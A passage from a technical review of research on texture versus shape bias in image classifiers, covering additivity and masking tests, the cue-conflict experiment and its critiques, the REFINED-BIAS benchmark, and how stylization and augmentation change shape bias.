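This matters for the additivity test because a regular grid of flat squares might look like a crossword even though a single square does not. The full grid would then lower the network's score for the object by more than the separate squares do in total, even if the network added up the evidence from the object perfectly. Brendel and Bethge's average colours are less conspicuous than black, but they still produce flat squares in a regular pattern, so some of the interactions in the deeper networks may have come from the mask.

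Even a real interaction between image parts need not involve shape. For example, a bag-of-features model with a non-linear classifier could count wheels but add no evidence after the first one. It would fail the additivity test even though it ignores where the wheels are.

### Whether the networks use the same evidence

Brendel and Bethge also compared the networks' outputs directly. The logits of VGG-16 correlated at 0.70 with those of BagNet-9, 0.79 with those of BagNet-17 and 0.88 with those of BagNet-33. They rightly treat these figures as only a first hint, because any two accurate classifiers will give bicycles high scores for "bicycle". BagNet also becomes more accurate as its patches grow, which could raise the correlation even if VGG-16 and BagNet still classified images differently.

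They then plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes against that of the ordinary networks, with VGG-11 against VGG-16 for comparison. The networks did poorly on broadly the same classes. This too is weak evidence of a shared method, since some classes are difficult for any classifier because they closely resemble others or because their photographs contain several objects. Two networks can also have the same accuracy on a class but misclassify different photographs.

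The masking experiment bears more directly on which parts of the image matter. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's evidence maps to choose 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and covered them before showing the image to another network. They did the same with maps from four attribution methods, which calculate the importance of each pixel from the inner workings of the network under test. DeepLIFT was the most effective of the four. The table shows the average probability that each network still gave to its leading class, so lower values mean that the map found more important squares:

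| Network under test | DeepLIFT map | BagNet-9 map | BagNet-17 map | BagNet-33 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

BagNet's maps did better than DeepLIFT's in every case except BagNet-33 on VGG-16. This is surprising because BagNet is a separate network, and its maps contain no information about the network being tested. The image regions BagNet uses as evidence evidently matter to the other networks too.

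The result is less informative about how the networks combine that evidence. A network that relies on how two wheels and a frame fit together also depends on those parts being visible, so covering them would impair it as much as a network that only counts them. Part of BagNet's advantage may also come from weaknesses in the attribution methods, which may not find the pixels that matter most.

Masking with the BagNet-17 map left VGG-16 with a probability of 0.151 and DenseNet-169 with 0.326. Brendel and Bethge take this difference as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. But DenseNet-169 could also have kept a higher probability because it was more confident before the masking, or because it recognised more separate clues and could lose some of them without relying on their arrangement.

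### Why the conclusion fits VGG-16 best

VGG-16 keeps most of its accuracy when images are scrambled, has weak interactions between distant image parts, and is the most sensitive to small masks. None of these results is decisive alone, but each has a different weakness. For example, the statistic used in the additivity test could hide interactions, which would not affect the scrambling result. A network that depended heavily on global shape would be unlikely to produce all three results.

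Global shape can also explain little of VGG-16's accuracy. VGG-16 reaches 90.1% on clean images, only 2.5 percentage points above BagNet-33's 87.6%, and some of that difference could come from better local features. It is therefore reasonable to describe VGG-16 as mostly summing local evidence, even though its receptive field covers nearly the whole image.

The evidence indicates that ResNets and DenseNets depend on many of the same parts of an image as BagNet, but that the contributions of those parts do not add up as neatly. Brendel and Bethge say that invariance to spatial relationships is present "to varying degrees" in common networks, including ResNet-50, although they have no scrambling result for that network. Their more cautious statement, that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part", fits the results better than their suggestion that progress since the older bag-of-features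 models came mostly from fine-tuning.

### Additivity in newer networks

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* includes a close relative of the additivity test. It divides an image into squares, shows the network each square alone, and adds up the resulting feature vectors. It then compares the sum with the feature vector of the complete image by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the following results, grey covers the rest of the image:

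| Width of each square | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 56 pixels | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 32 pixels | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 16 pixels | 0.44 | 0.09 |

ResNet-50 comes closer to additivity than the transformer, especially for small squares. The paper attributes this to attention, which lets distant patches influence one another from the first layer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because ResNet-50's features are never negative, which tends to raise the similarity between any two of its vectors. Using a masking method that keeps covered areas out of the computation raises ResNet-50's score for 32-pixel squares from 0.49 to 0.71. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so, like Pearson correlation, it can be high even when the two vectors differ in size.

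Inserting patches from other pictures gives similar results. In a purely additive model, such a patch contributes its full evidence, however badly it fits the scene. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) inserted these patches into test images and found that ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, lost much more accuracy than Swin, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. Swin was apparently better at discounting out-of-place evidence, but the patches also covered parts of the original object, so the effect may not come from context alone. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that transformers also differ among themselves in how much they rely on attention between distant patches.

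The broadest later study of interactions examines pairs of patches. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, write $v(S)$ for a network's output when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible. The interaction between patches $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\Delta v(i,j,S)=\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big]-\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The first bracket is what patch $i$ contributes when $j$ is visible, and the second is what it contributes when $j$ is hidden. If $v$ is additive, the two are equal and the interaction is zero. Deng and colleagues averaged the interaction over contexts $S$ of a given size and measured its strength in AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, several ResNets and five kinds of vision transformer. In all of them, patches interacted strongly when almost none or almost all of the rest of the image was visible, and more weakly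 when about half the image was visible.

Deng and colleagues argue that this happens because medium-sized contexts vary too much. In an image of 12 patches, a given pair has one context containing none of the other ten patches and one containing all of them, but 252 containing exactly five. During training, these many contexts pull the weights in different directions, and much of their influence cancels out. The predicted curve matches the measurements closely, but only after the real number of patches is replaced with a much smaller effective number, which makes the match weaker evidence for the explanation.

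Strong interactions in nearly complete images suggest that these networks do more than add up independent evidence. It is hard to tell how much more, because the strengths are relative to each network's own average. VGG-16 and a transformer could have the same curve even if one had far weaker interactions overall. The curve also shows how interaction strength varies with the amount of visible context, not with the distance between the two patches, so it cannot confirm or refute the 30-pixel result for VGG-16. For image classifiers, Deng and colleagues suggest using the log odds of the correct class as $v$. The log odds depend non-linearly on the scores of all the other classes, so even a BagNet would show some interactions by this measure.

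The training task also affects which interactions develop. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that training a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images strengthens the interactions in medium-sized contexts, the ones that ordinary training leaves weakest.

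## The cue-conflict experiment: the shape of one object with the texture of another

Scrambling an image tests whether a network needs the layout of the parts, but not what it recognises in each part. A small patch of a cat's head contains both fur and the contour of an ear, and either could identify the cat. Geirhos and colleagues put the two cues in conflict by giving a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 classified the picture as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, and its next two answers were indri (a lemur) and black swan.

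### Why silhouettes and edge drawings could not settle the question

The experiment used 16 everyday categories, such as airplanes, bears and ovens. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. The textures were typically patches of skin or fur for animals, and often pictures of many such objects crowded together for bottles, clocks and other manufactured objects. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) classified correctly, so that a later preference for one cue could not be due to a failure to recognise the other in its original picture.

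The experiment began with pictures that had no conflict between shape and texture. People and networks recognised nearly all the objects and textures, and removing the colour from the objects made no difference. The networks did much worse than people on solid black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

A network that relies on shape in photographs might still fail on these images, as it might on sketches, because they look so unlike the photographs it was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture cues, so that a network could answer with either.

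### Making the conflicting images

They used style transfer, which extends the texture synthesis that Brendel and Bethge used to scramble images. Besides matching the Gram matrices of a texture, it tries to match the feature maps of an object photograph. If $F$ and $G$ are the feature maps and Gram matrices of the image in progress, the program changes the pixels to reduce

$$L=\alpha\sum_{i,k}\big(F_{ik}-F_{ik}^{\text{object}}\big)^2+\beta\sum_{i,j}\big(G_{ij}-G_{ij}^{\text{texture}}\big)^2.$$

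The $\alpha$ term compares the responses at each position $k$, so it keeps the object's contours in place. The $\beta$ term transfers the surface pattern without its layout. The two terms use different layers of the network.

The researchers made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category. Pairing every object with every texture would have produced 7,680. One person could judge the smaller set in 47 minutes. The researchers excluded 80 images from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture.

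### What the participants and networks did

Each trial began with a small square in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image and then 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single forward pass. The main text gives the image's exposure time as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives it as 200. The appendix is probably right, because only the shorter time fits its total of 2,200 milliseconds per trial.

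Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and included the line "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression."

Ten people took the main cue-conflict test. The study's totals of 97 observers and 48,560 trials cover nine experiments, including the tests without conflict and three controls.

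The networks received the same images and had the same 16 options as the people. Geirhos and colleagues grouped the relevant ImageNet classes into these 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat", and took the category with the highest score as the answer.

### Calculating shape bias

An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the cues:

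$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

The results for people and networks were almost opposite:

| Observer | Shape bias | Texture bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The texture bias also appeared in the much deeper ResNet-152, the compact SqueezeNet, and a ResNet-101 trained on a different photo dataset. ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, so the texture bias is not built into the architecture.

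Because the formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, very different networks can get the same score. Three invented networks, each tested on 1,200 images, show the effect:

| Hypothetical network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 560 | 400 | 30% |
| B | 30 | 70 | 1,100 | 30% |
| C | 240 | 160 | 800 | 60% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although B identifies either cue in only one image out of twelve. C gives no more shape answers than A, but its shape bias is twice as high because it gives fewer texture answers.

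Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue, and real networks give many of them. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports shape and texture matches separately. Its ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. The remaining 39.9% of its answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. The images were evidently less natural than the researchers had hoped, so they did not entirely avoid the problem with silhouettes and drawings.

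Wrong answers can also pull the score towards 50%. A program that chose among the 16 categories at random would match the shape and the texture equally often, so its shape bias would be 50%. This effect could make AlexNet's texture bias look weaker than it is, but it cannot explain the scores of people or VGG-16, which are far from 50% in opposite directions. AlexNet's score is also less stable than the others. Hermann and colleagues measured 28.2% for their version, almost 15 points below the original figure.

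### Colour and local shape in the texture cue

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment, one of which is that the texture cue also carries colour and local shape. Its example is an image that combines the shape of a boat with a texture made from chairs. A network that answers "chair" might be recognising parts of chairs by their contours.

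Geirhos and colleagues anticipated part of this, since their definition of texture includes groups of repeated objects. The result is consistent with that definition, but it is weaker because a preference for texture may include a preference for small repeated shapes. The design also does not control for colour. The greyscale test used ordinary objects, whose shape and texture agreed, and none of the nine experiments removed colour from the conflicting images, so some of the elephant answers could be due to the grey of the skin.

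The shape cue is not pure either. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately many ImageNet networks recognised each category in different kinds of image. Across categories, accuracy on the shapes in cue-conflict images was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings, but not with accuracy on silhouettes. A shape answer may therefore come from local contours, such as a cat's ear, without involving the global outline. Accuracy on the textures was also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images. Kim and colleagues attribute this to shape leaking into the texture cue, but it could also be because some categories are easier to recognise in any form.

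### Texture in the background

Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture covers the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. The original object photographs had white backgrounds, but style transfer covered these too, so a knife with elephant skin appears against more elephant skin. This matters because ResNet-50 averages its scores over all positions, many of which contain only texture in these images.

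In a control experiment described in the appendix, Geirhos and colleagues cut texture images into the outlines of other objects and left everything outside the outline white. The 32 people who saw these filled silhouettes still favoured shape, and the networks had a weaker texture bias than in the main experiment. The researchers found the results hard to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in such images. The silhouettes also lack the outlined object's internal contours, so they remove some of the shape cue along with the background texture.

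Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, made a cleaner test by changing only the backgrounds of the original conflicting images. In the following results for ResNet-50, multiplying the shape bias by the share of answers that matched either cue gives the approximate share of shape answers, and texture answers make up the rest of the matches:

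| Image | Shape bias | Matches either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape background | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

Removing the texture from the background turned a strong texture bias into a shape bias, even though the object kept its conflicting texture. The shape bias rose above one half with a white background, which could have exaggerated the effect by making the outline unusually clear, and also with a landscape. Shrinking the object raised the shape bias further. Wolff and Wolff explain that the textured area shrinks with the square of the object's size, while the outline's length shrinks only in proportion to it.

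The last two rows also show the formula's weakness in real data. Reducing the object from 50% to 25% size slightly increased the shape bias, even though the share of shape answers fell from about 50% to 38%.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect of the background with a method from child psychology. An experimenter shows a child a new object with a made-up name, then shows two other objects, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and asks which has the same name. For networks, the researchers compared the lists of numbers that the network produced for each image just before its final classifier. They counted a shape decision when the list for the same-shape image was more similar to the list for the first image. This method discards no trials.

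With the texture at full strength in the background, ResNet-50 made shape decisions in only 2% of trials. As the researchers faded the background to white, the share rose to slightly above half. They found a similar pattern with Geirhos and colleagues' classification method.

A ResNet-50 with random weights also had a fairly strong shape bias in this test. Two images with the same shape in the same place share many pixels, which might be enough to explain the bias. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. All the networks still favoured shape, so overlapping pixels cannot be the whole explanation. But the result for random weights shows that a network can treat images with the same shape as similar without having learned anything about objects.

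The objection about the background is the most damaging of the three, because accounting for it changes which cue predominates in the networks' choices. People and networks still differ, however. People saw the same textured backgrounds and chose the shape almost every time, presumably because they separated the object from its surroundings, which ResNet-50 evidently did to a much lesser extent.

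### Icons on the response screen

The third objection concerns the human participants, who answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories. Burgert and colleagues suggest that these icons encouraged participants to match shapes, particularly when they were unsure.

Some details of the procedure make a large effect of the icons less likely. The response screen appeared only after the image and the noise. Participants had named all 16 categories beforehand and completed 320 practice trials with ordinary photographs, so they did not need to work out what each icon meant. However, no version of the experiment used written category names, and the practice trials did not separate shape from texture.

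Two controls varied the instructions. Ten people were told to ignore texture and choose the shape, and their answers were almost the same as those under neutral instructions. Another ten were told to ignore shape and choose the texture, yet they still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. But both controls kept the icons, so they cannot rule out that the response screen influenced the answers.

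The participants may also have been unable to identify many of the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflicting images, those people named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Geirhos and colleagues' participants had recognised almost all the original texture pictures, which suggests that style transfer made the textures harder to identify. Part of the human score of 95.9% may therefore come from images in which people could name only one of the cues.

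### REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that separates the cues

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that shows shape and texture in separate images. They chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each category.

To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranges them. The researchers then removed by hand any images that did not show the intended cue clearly, but skipping this step did not change their main conclusions.

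They measured how consistently people labelled the old and new images using Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is the average agreement between pairs of people and $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa does not measure whether the labels are correct, so the table also gives accuracy:

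| Images | Kappa, shape | Kappa, texture | Accuracy, shape | Accuracy, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |

The new images are much clearer, partly because the cues are purer. It also helped that Kim and colleagues chose categories that are easy to recognise by one cue, and that the 66 people who judged the new images had to name only one cue in each.

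The benchmark also ranks all the network's class scores, instead of restricting the answer to a few categories, and averages the reciprocal of the correct label's rank. If the correct label comes first, second and fourth on three shape images, the shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Texture sensitivity is calculated in the same way. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. Reporting the two sensitivities separately as well distinguishes a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither, which the ratio alone may not do.

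This changes the order of the networks. The table compares Kim and colleagues' measurements on the old images with the new sensitivities and the shape preference that follows from them:

| Network | Old shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
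| AlexNet | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks in the original experiment, but here its shape bias is lower than that of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is no longer biased towards texture. The last row shows a ResNet-50 trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it. It appears strongly biased towards shape on the old images, but on the new ones it is less sensitive to both cues than the ordinary ResNet-50.

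The BagNets are a useful check because their architecture limits how much of an object they can process at once. Their old scores hardly vary with patch size, but their new shape sensitivity rises from 0.05 to 0.24 as the patches grow from 9 to 33 pixels. Among the CNNs Kim and colleagues tested, those with larger receptive fields tended to have higher shape sensitivity (a rank correlation of 0.94), and those with smaller fields tended to have higher texture sensitivity (0.91). The networks with larger fields also tended to be deeper, as in Araujo and colleagues' comparison, so field size may not be the cause.

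REFINED-BIAS also has problems. Its shape images, white contours on black, are no closer to photographs than the edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues considered inconclusive. CNNs recognised 46% of these images on average, a far higher share than for shapes in the conflicting images, but the unfamiliar format could still cause some of the remaining errors. The shape and texture scores come from different categories, so a high texture score might partly reflect that strawberries are easier to recognise than hourglasses. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods expected to increase shape preference did so, but those increases were no longer statistically significant on a set of less distinctive categories.

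### Winning a conflict and depending on a cue

Even with perfect images, a cue-conflict experiment would measure only which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. In ordinary photographs the two almost always agree, because an object shaped like a cat also has cat fur. Burgert and colleagues therefore distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict but still classify images well when that cue is removed.

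Two invented networks that add up evidence make the difference clear. Suppose each gives 5 units to an animal's texture, and the strongest wrong class in an ordinary cat photograph gets 2 units:

| Hypothetical network | Evidence from shape | Evidence from texture | Cat shape with elephant skin | Cat photograph without its texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 5 | "elephant", 5 to 4 | "cat", 4 to 2 |
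| E | 1 | 5 | "elephant", 5 to 1 | wrong class, 2 to 1 |

Only E depends on texture to recognise a cat, but the cue-conflict experiment cannot distinguish the two networks because both would have a shape bias of zero on such images. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to remove one cue from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy falls, which Burgert and colleagues did next.

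## How training changes the preference for texture

Shape and texture indicate the same label in ordinary photographs, so training on these photographs does little to stop a network from relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the label, and retrained ResNet-50 on it. Other researchers have since varied the crops, colours, training objective and type of camera, and measured how much each change affects shape bias.

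### Replacing every surface with a painting

Stylized-ImageNet contains each ImageNet photograph once, with its original label but in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One ring-tailed lemur may have thick brushstrokes instead of fur, while the next has the style of a different painting, so no surface pattern is typical of lemurs any more.

The style transfer that produced the cue-conflict images adjusts the pixels over many steps, which would take far too long for more than a million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used a faster method called AdaIN. It passes the photograph and the painting through a network and compares the responses of each filter. Let $X_i$ be the feature map of filter $i$ for the photograph, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and let $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of the same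 filter's responses to the painting. The new feature map is

$$\hat X_i=\hat\sigma_i\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\hat\mu_i,$$

and a second network turns the new maps back into pixels. Suppose a filter responds to the photograph with 1 and 3 at two positions, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If its responses to the painting have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new responses are 6 and 14. The stronger response is still at the second position, which is why the contours stay where they were, while the overall level and contrast now come from the painting.

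A second advantage of AdaIN was that the test images had been made with a different technique, so a network could not raise its shape bias just by adapting to one program's artefacts.

Training for 60 passes through the stylized images raised the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. In many of the 16 categories, the model's shape bias was almost as high as that of the human participants.

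### What BagNets can do with the stylized images

A higher shape bias need not mean that the network uses a wider view of the image. To check whether small patches were still enough, Geirhos and colleagues trained the three BagNets on the stylized images as well. The table gives top-5 accuracy for every combination of training and test set:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylized | Trained and tested on stylized | Trained on stylized, tested on ImageNet |
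|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

Every network is less accurate on stylized images, and the drop is larger for networks with smaller windows. Between the first and third columns of figures, accuracy falls by 13.9 points for ResNet-50, 37.5 for BagNet-33, 51.0 for BagNet-17 and 60.0 for BagNet-9. BagNet-33 trails ResNet-50 by 6.5 points on ordinary photographs and by 30.1 on stylized ones. Patches of 9×9 pixels, which were enough to identify most ImageNet photographs, are nearly useless once the texture of a random painting has replaced the original. Networks that combine information over longer distances therefore have an advantage on the stylized set.

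The comparison doesn't establish that ResNet-50 uses the global shape of objects. A network with a wider window also sees more of the brushwork, and could use it to estimate and discount the style without combining the parts of an object. BagNets are also smaller, which may lower their accuracy more on a harder task. Even so, BagNet-33's score of 48.9% is almost a hundred times the chance level. Since the surfaces carry hardly any information about the class, much of this score presumably comes from local shapes such as eyes and beaks, which AdaIN leaves roughly in place.

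The other two columns are informative about transfer. A ResNet-50 that has only seen photographs recognises 16.4% of the stylized images, but one trained on stylized images recognises 82.6% of the photographs without any further training. Texture is a cue that works only as long as it stays intact, whereas the contours that survive stylization are also present in the original photograph. (The stylized network had learned ImageNet first, so it may have retained something from that too.)

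### The claimed benefits

Geirhos and colleagues also claim in the title of the texture-bias paper that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. They compared four ways of training ResNet-50, measuring each network's ImageNet accuracy and how well it served as the basis for a Pascal VOC object detector, which must draw a box around each object in an image. The last column is an error score (lower is better) averaged over 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.

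| Training | ImageNet top-1 | Pascal detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The researchers call the last network Shape-ResNet. It is 0.59 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network, or about 295 of the 50,000 test images, but it also had more training. Its gain in object detection is larger. Their explanation is that bounding boxes follow the outlines of objects, so a network that represents shape should place them better.

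The second row of the table does not fit that explanation well. The network trained only on stylized images has the 81% shape bias, but it is no better than the standard network at detection or in corruption error. The improvements appear only when training combines photographs and stylized images, as one would expect if the stylized images helped mainly by adding variety.

This comparison slightly understates the stylized network's robustness, because its corruption error is almost the same even though its accuracy on clean images is 16 points lower. It does better than the standard network on 10 of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, but much worse on some others, such as defocus blur and changes in brightness. In a separate test with distortions of increasing strength, it beat the standard network on almost every type and came close to human accuracy, although it wasn't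 trained on any of the distortions. Blur was again the exception. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that paintings contain too much fine detail and make the network rely on sharp edges.

### Whether shape bias causes the robustness

Training on stylized images makes texture useless for classification and exposes the network to a wide range of colours and surface patterns. Either effect could protect against noise and fog. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects by raising shape bias without the paintings used for stylization.

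They used an edge-detection network to turn each photograph into an edge map, a drawing with only black and white pixels that keeps the contours and removes the texture. To save computation, they worked with 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50. They trained each network first on one variant of the images, such as the edge maps or the stylized images, and then on that variant and the photographs together.

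On 400 cue-conflict images, the network trained on photographs alone classified 63 by shape, the stylized one 144, and the edge-map one 155. The 11-image difference between the last two could be chance. Mummadi and colleagues widened it with style randomization, which applies the AdaIN formula inside the network but draws the new mean and standard deviation at random instead of taking them from a painting. The stylized network then classified 156 images by shape and the edge-map network 193.

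The edge-map network and the stylized one had the same accuracy on clean images, but only stylization considerably improved performance on corrupted images, such as those with Gaussian blur. If shape bias were the source of the robustness, the edge-map network should have been at least as robust as the stylized one.

Two further variants show that a strong shape bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for high robustness. Transferring the style of paintings to the edge maps gave the highest shape bias of all, but averaging those stylized drawings with the original photographs gave the greatest robustness, even though it restored the textures and strongly reduced the shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles accounts for the robustness and that shape bias is only a byproduct.

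The experiment used only 20 classes and one small architecture, so it can't rule out that shape helps against some corruptions in larger networks. Edge maps also look nothing like foggy or noisy photographs, so training on them may teach the wrong kind of shape knowledge. But the burden of proof is now on those who claim that shape bias causes robustness to corruptions. The original evidence for that claim was that the two increased together under stylization, and the original corruption scores don't show this consistently.

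### Crops, colours and noise

Stylization is a drastic and rather unnatural intervention. Hermann and colleagues examined whether routine details of training cause texture bias, and traced much of it to a step that most researchers take for granted.

Standard training cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering as little as 8% of its area, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. This produces many variations of each image and improves accuracy. But the crops often leave out the outline of the whole object, while usually keeping its texture. For example, a small crop from a picture of a bicycle may contain only some spokes and a pedal, and the network is still trained to label it "bicycle".

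When the researchers used a fixed crop from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. The shape bias of AlexNet, VGG-16 and a larger network called Inception-ResNet v2 also rose, by 5 to 9 points. All four networks lost 3 to 9 points of accuracy on ImageNet because their training images were less varied.

Differences of this kind may also explain why published scores for the same architecture disagree. In the original experiment, a Caffe implementation of AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues later reported 25.3% for a PyTorch version, which uses random crops.

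Hermann and colleagues then altered the appearance of the training images. They applied each change to a random half of the examples. Gaussian noise alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, distorting the colours to 25.8% and blurring to 25.2%. A filter that emphasises edges reached only 24.8%, though one might have expected it to favour shape the most. Rotating the images by quarter turns had no effect. The effects of the successful changes added up:

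| Training, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
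| Changes applied to 75% of examples | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last network prefers shape to texture although its training used no paintings. As shape bias increased, shape answers replaced texture answers almost one for one, since the share of answers that match either cue hardly changes (60.1% in the first row and 61.6% in the last). The formula for shape bias does not guarantee this, because shape bias would also rise if only texture answers became less common.

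The later changes lose more accuracy for each point of shape bias they add. The first three raise the shape bias by 16.6 points and lower ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The rest raise the shape bias by another 26.1 points and lower accuracy by 4.8 points. Some of this loss is expected because ImageNet includes many dog breeds that differ mainly in their coats.

The sketch column, which reports accuracy on hand-drawn pictures of the ImageNet classes, gives reason to doubt that the later gains in shape bias are worth much. Sketch accuracy rises by more than 7 points with the first three changes, then barely moves while shape bias climbs from 36% to 62%.

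### Training without labels

ImageNet's labels might encourage a texture bias, because telling similar breeds apart requires a network to look at fur. Hermann and colleagues tested this with networks that learn from images without labels. In one method, the network has to determine the angle of an image rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. Exemplar training teaches the network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same image. SimCLR is a more elaborate version of the same idea, and BigBiGAN learns by generating images. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers and trained only a new classifier on the ImageNet labels.

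| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
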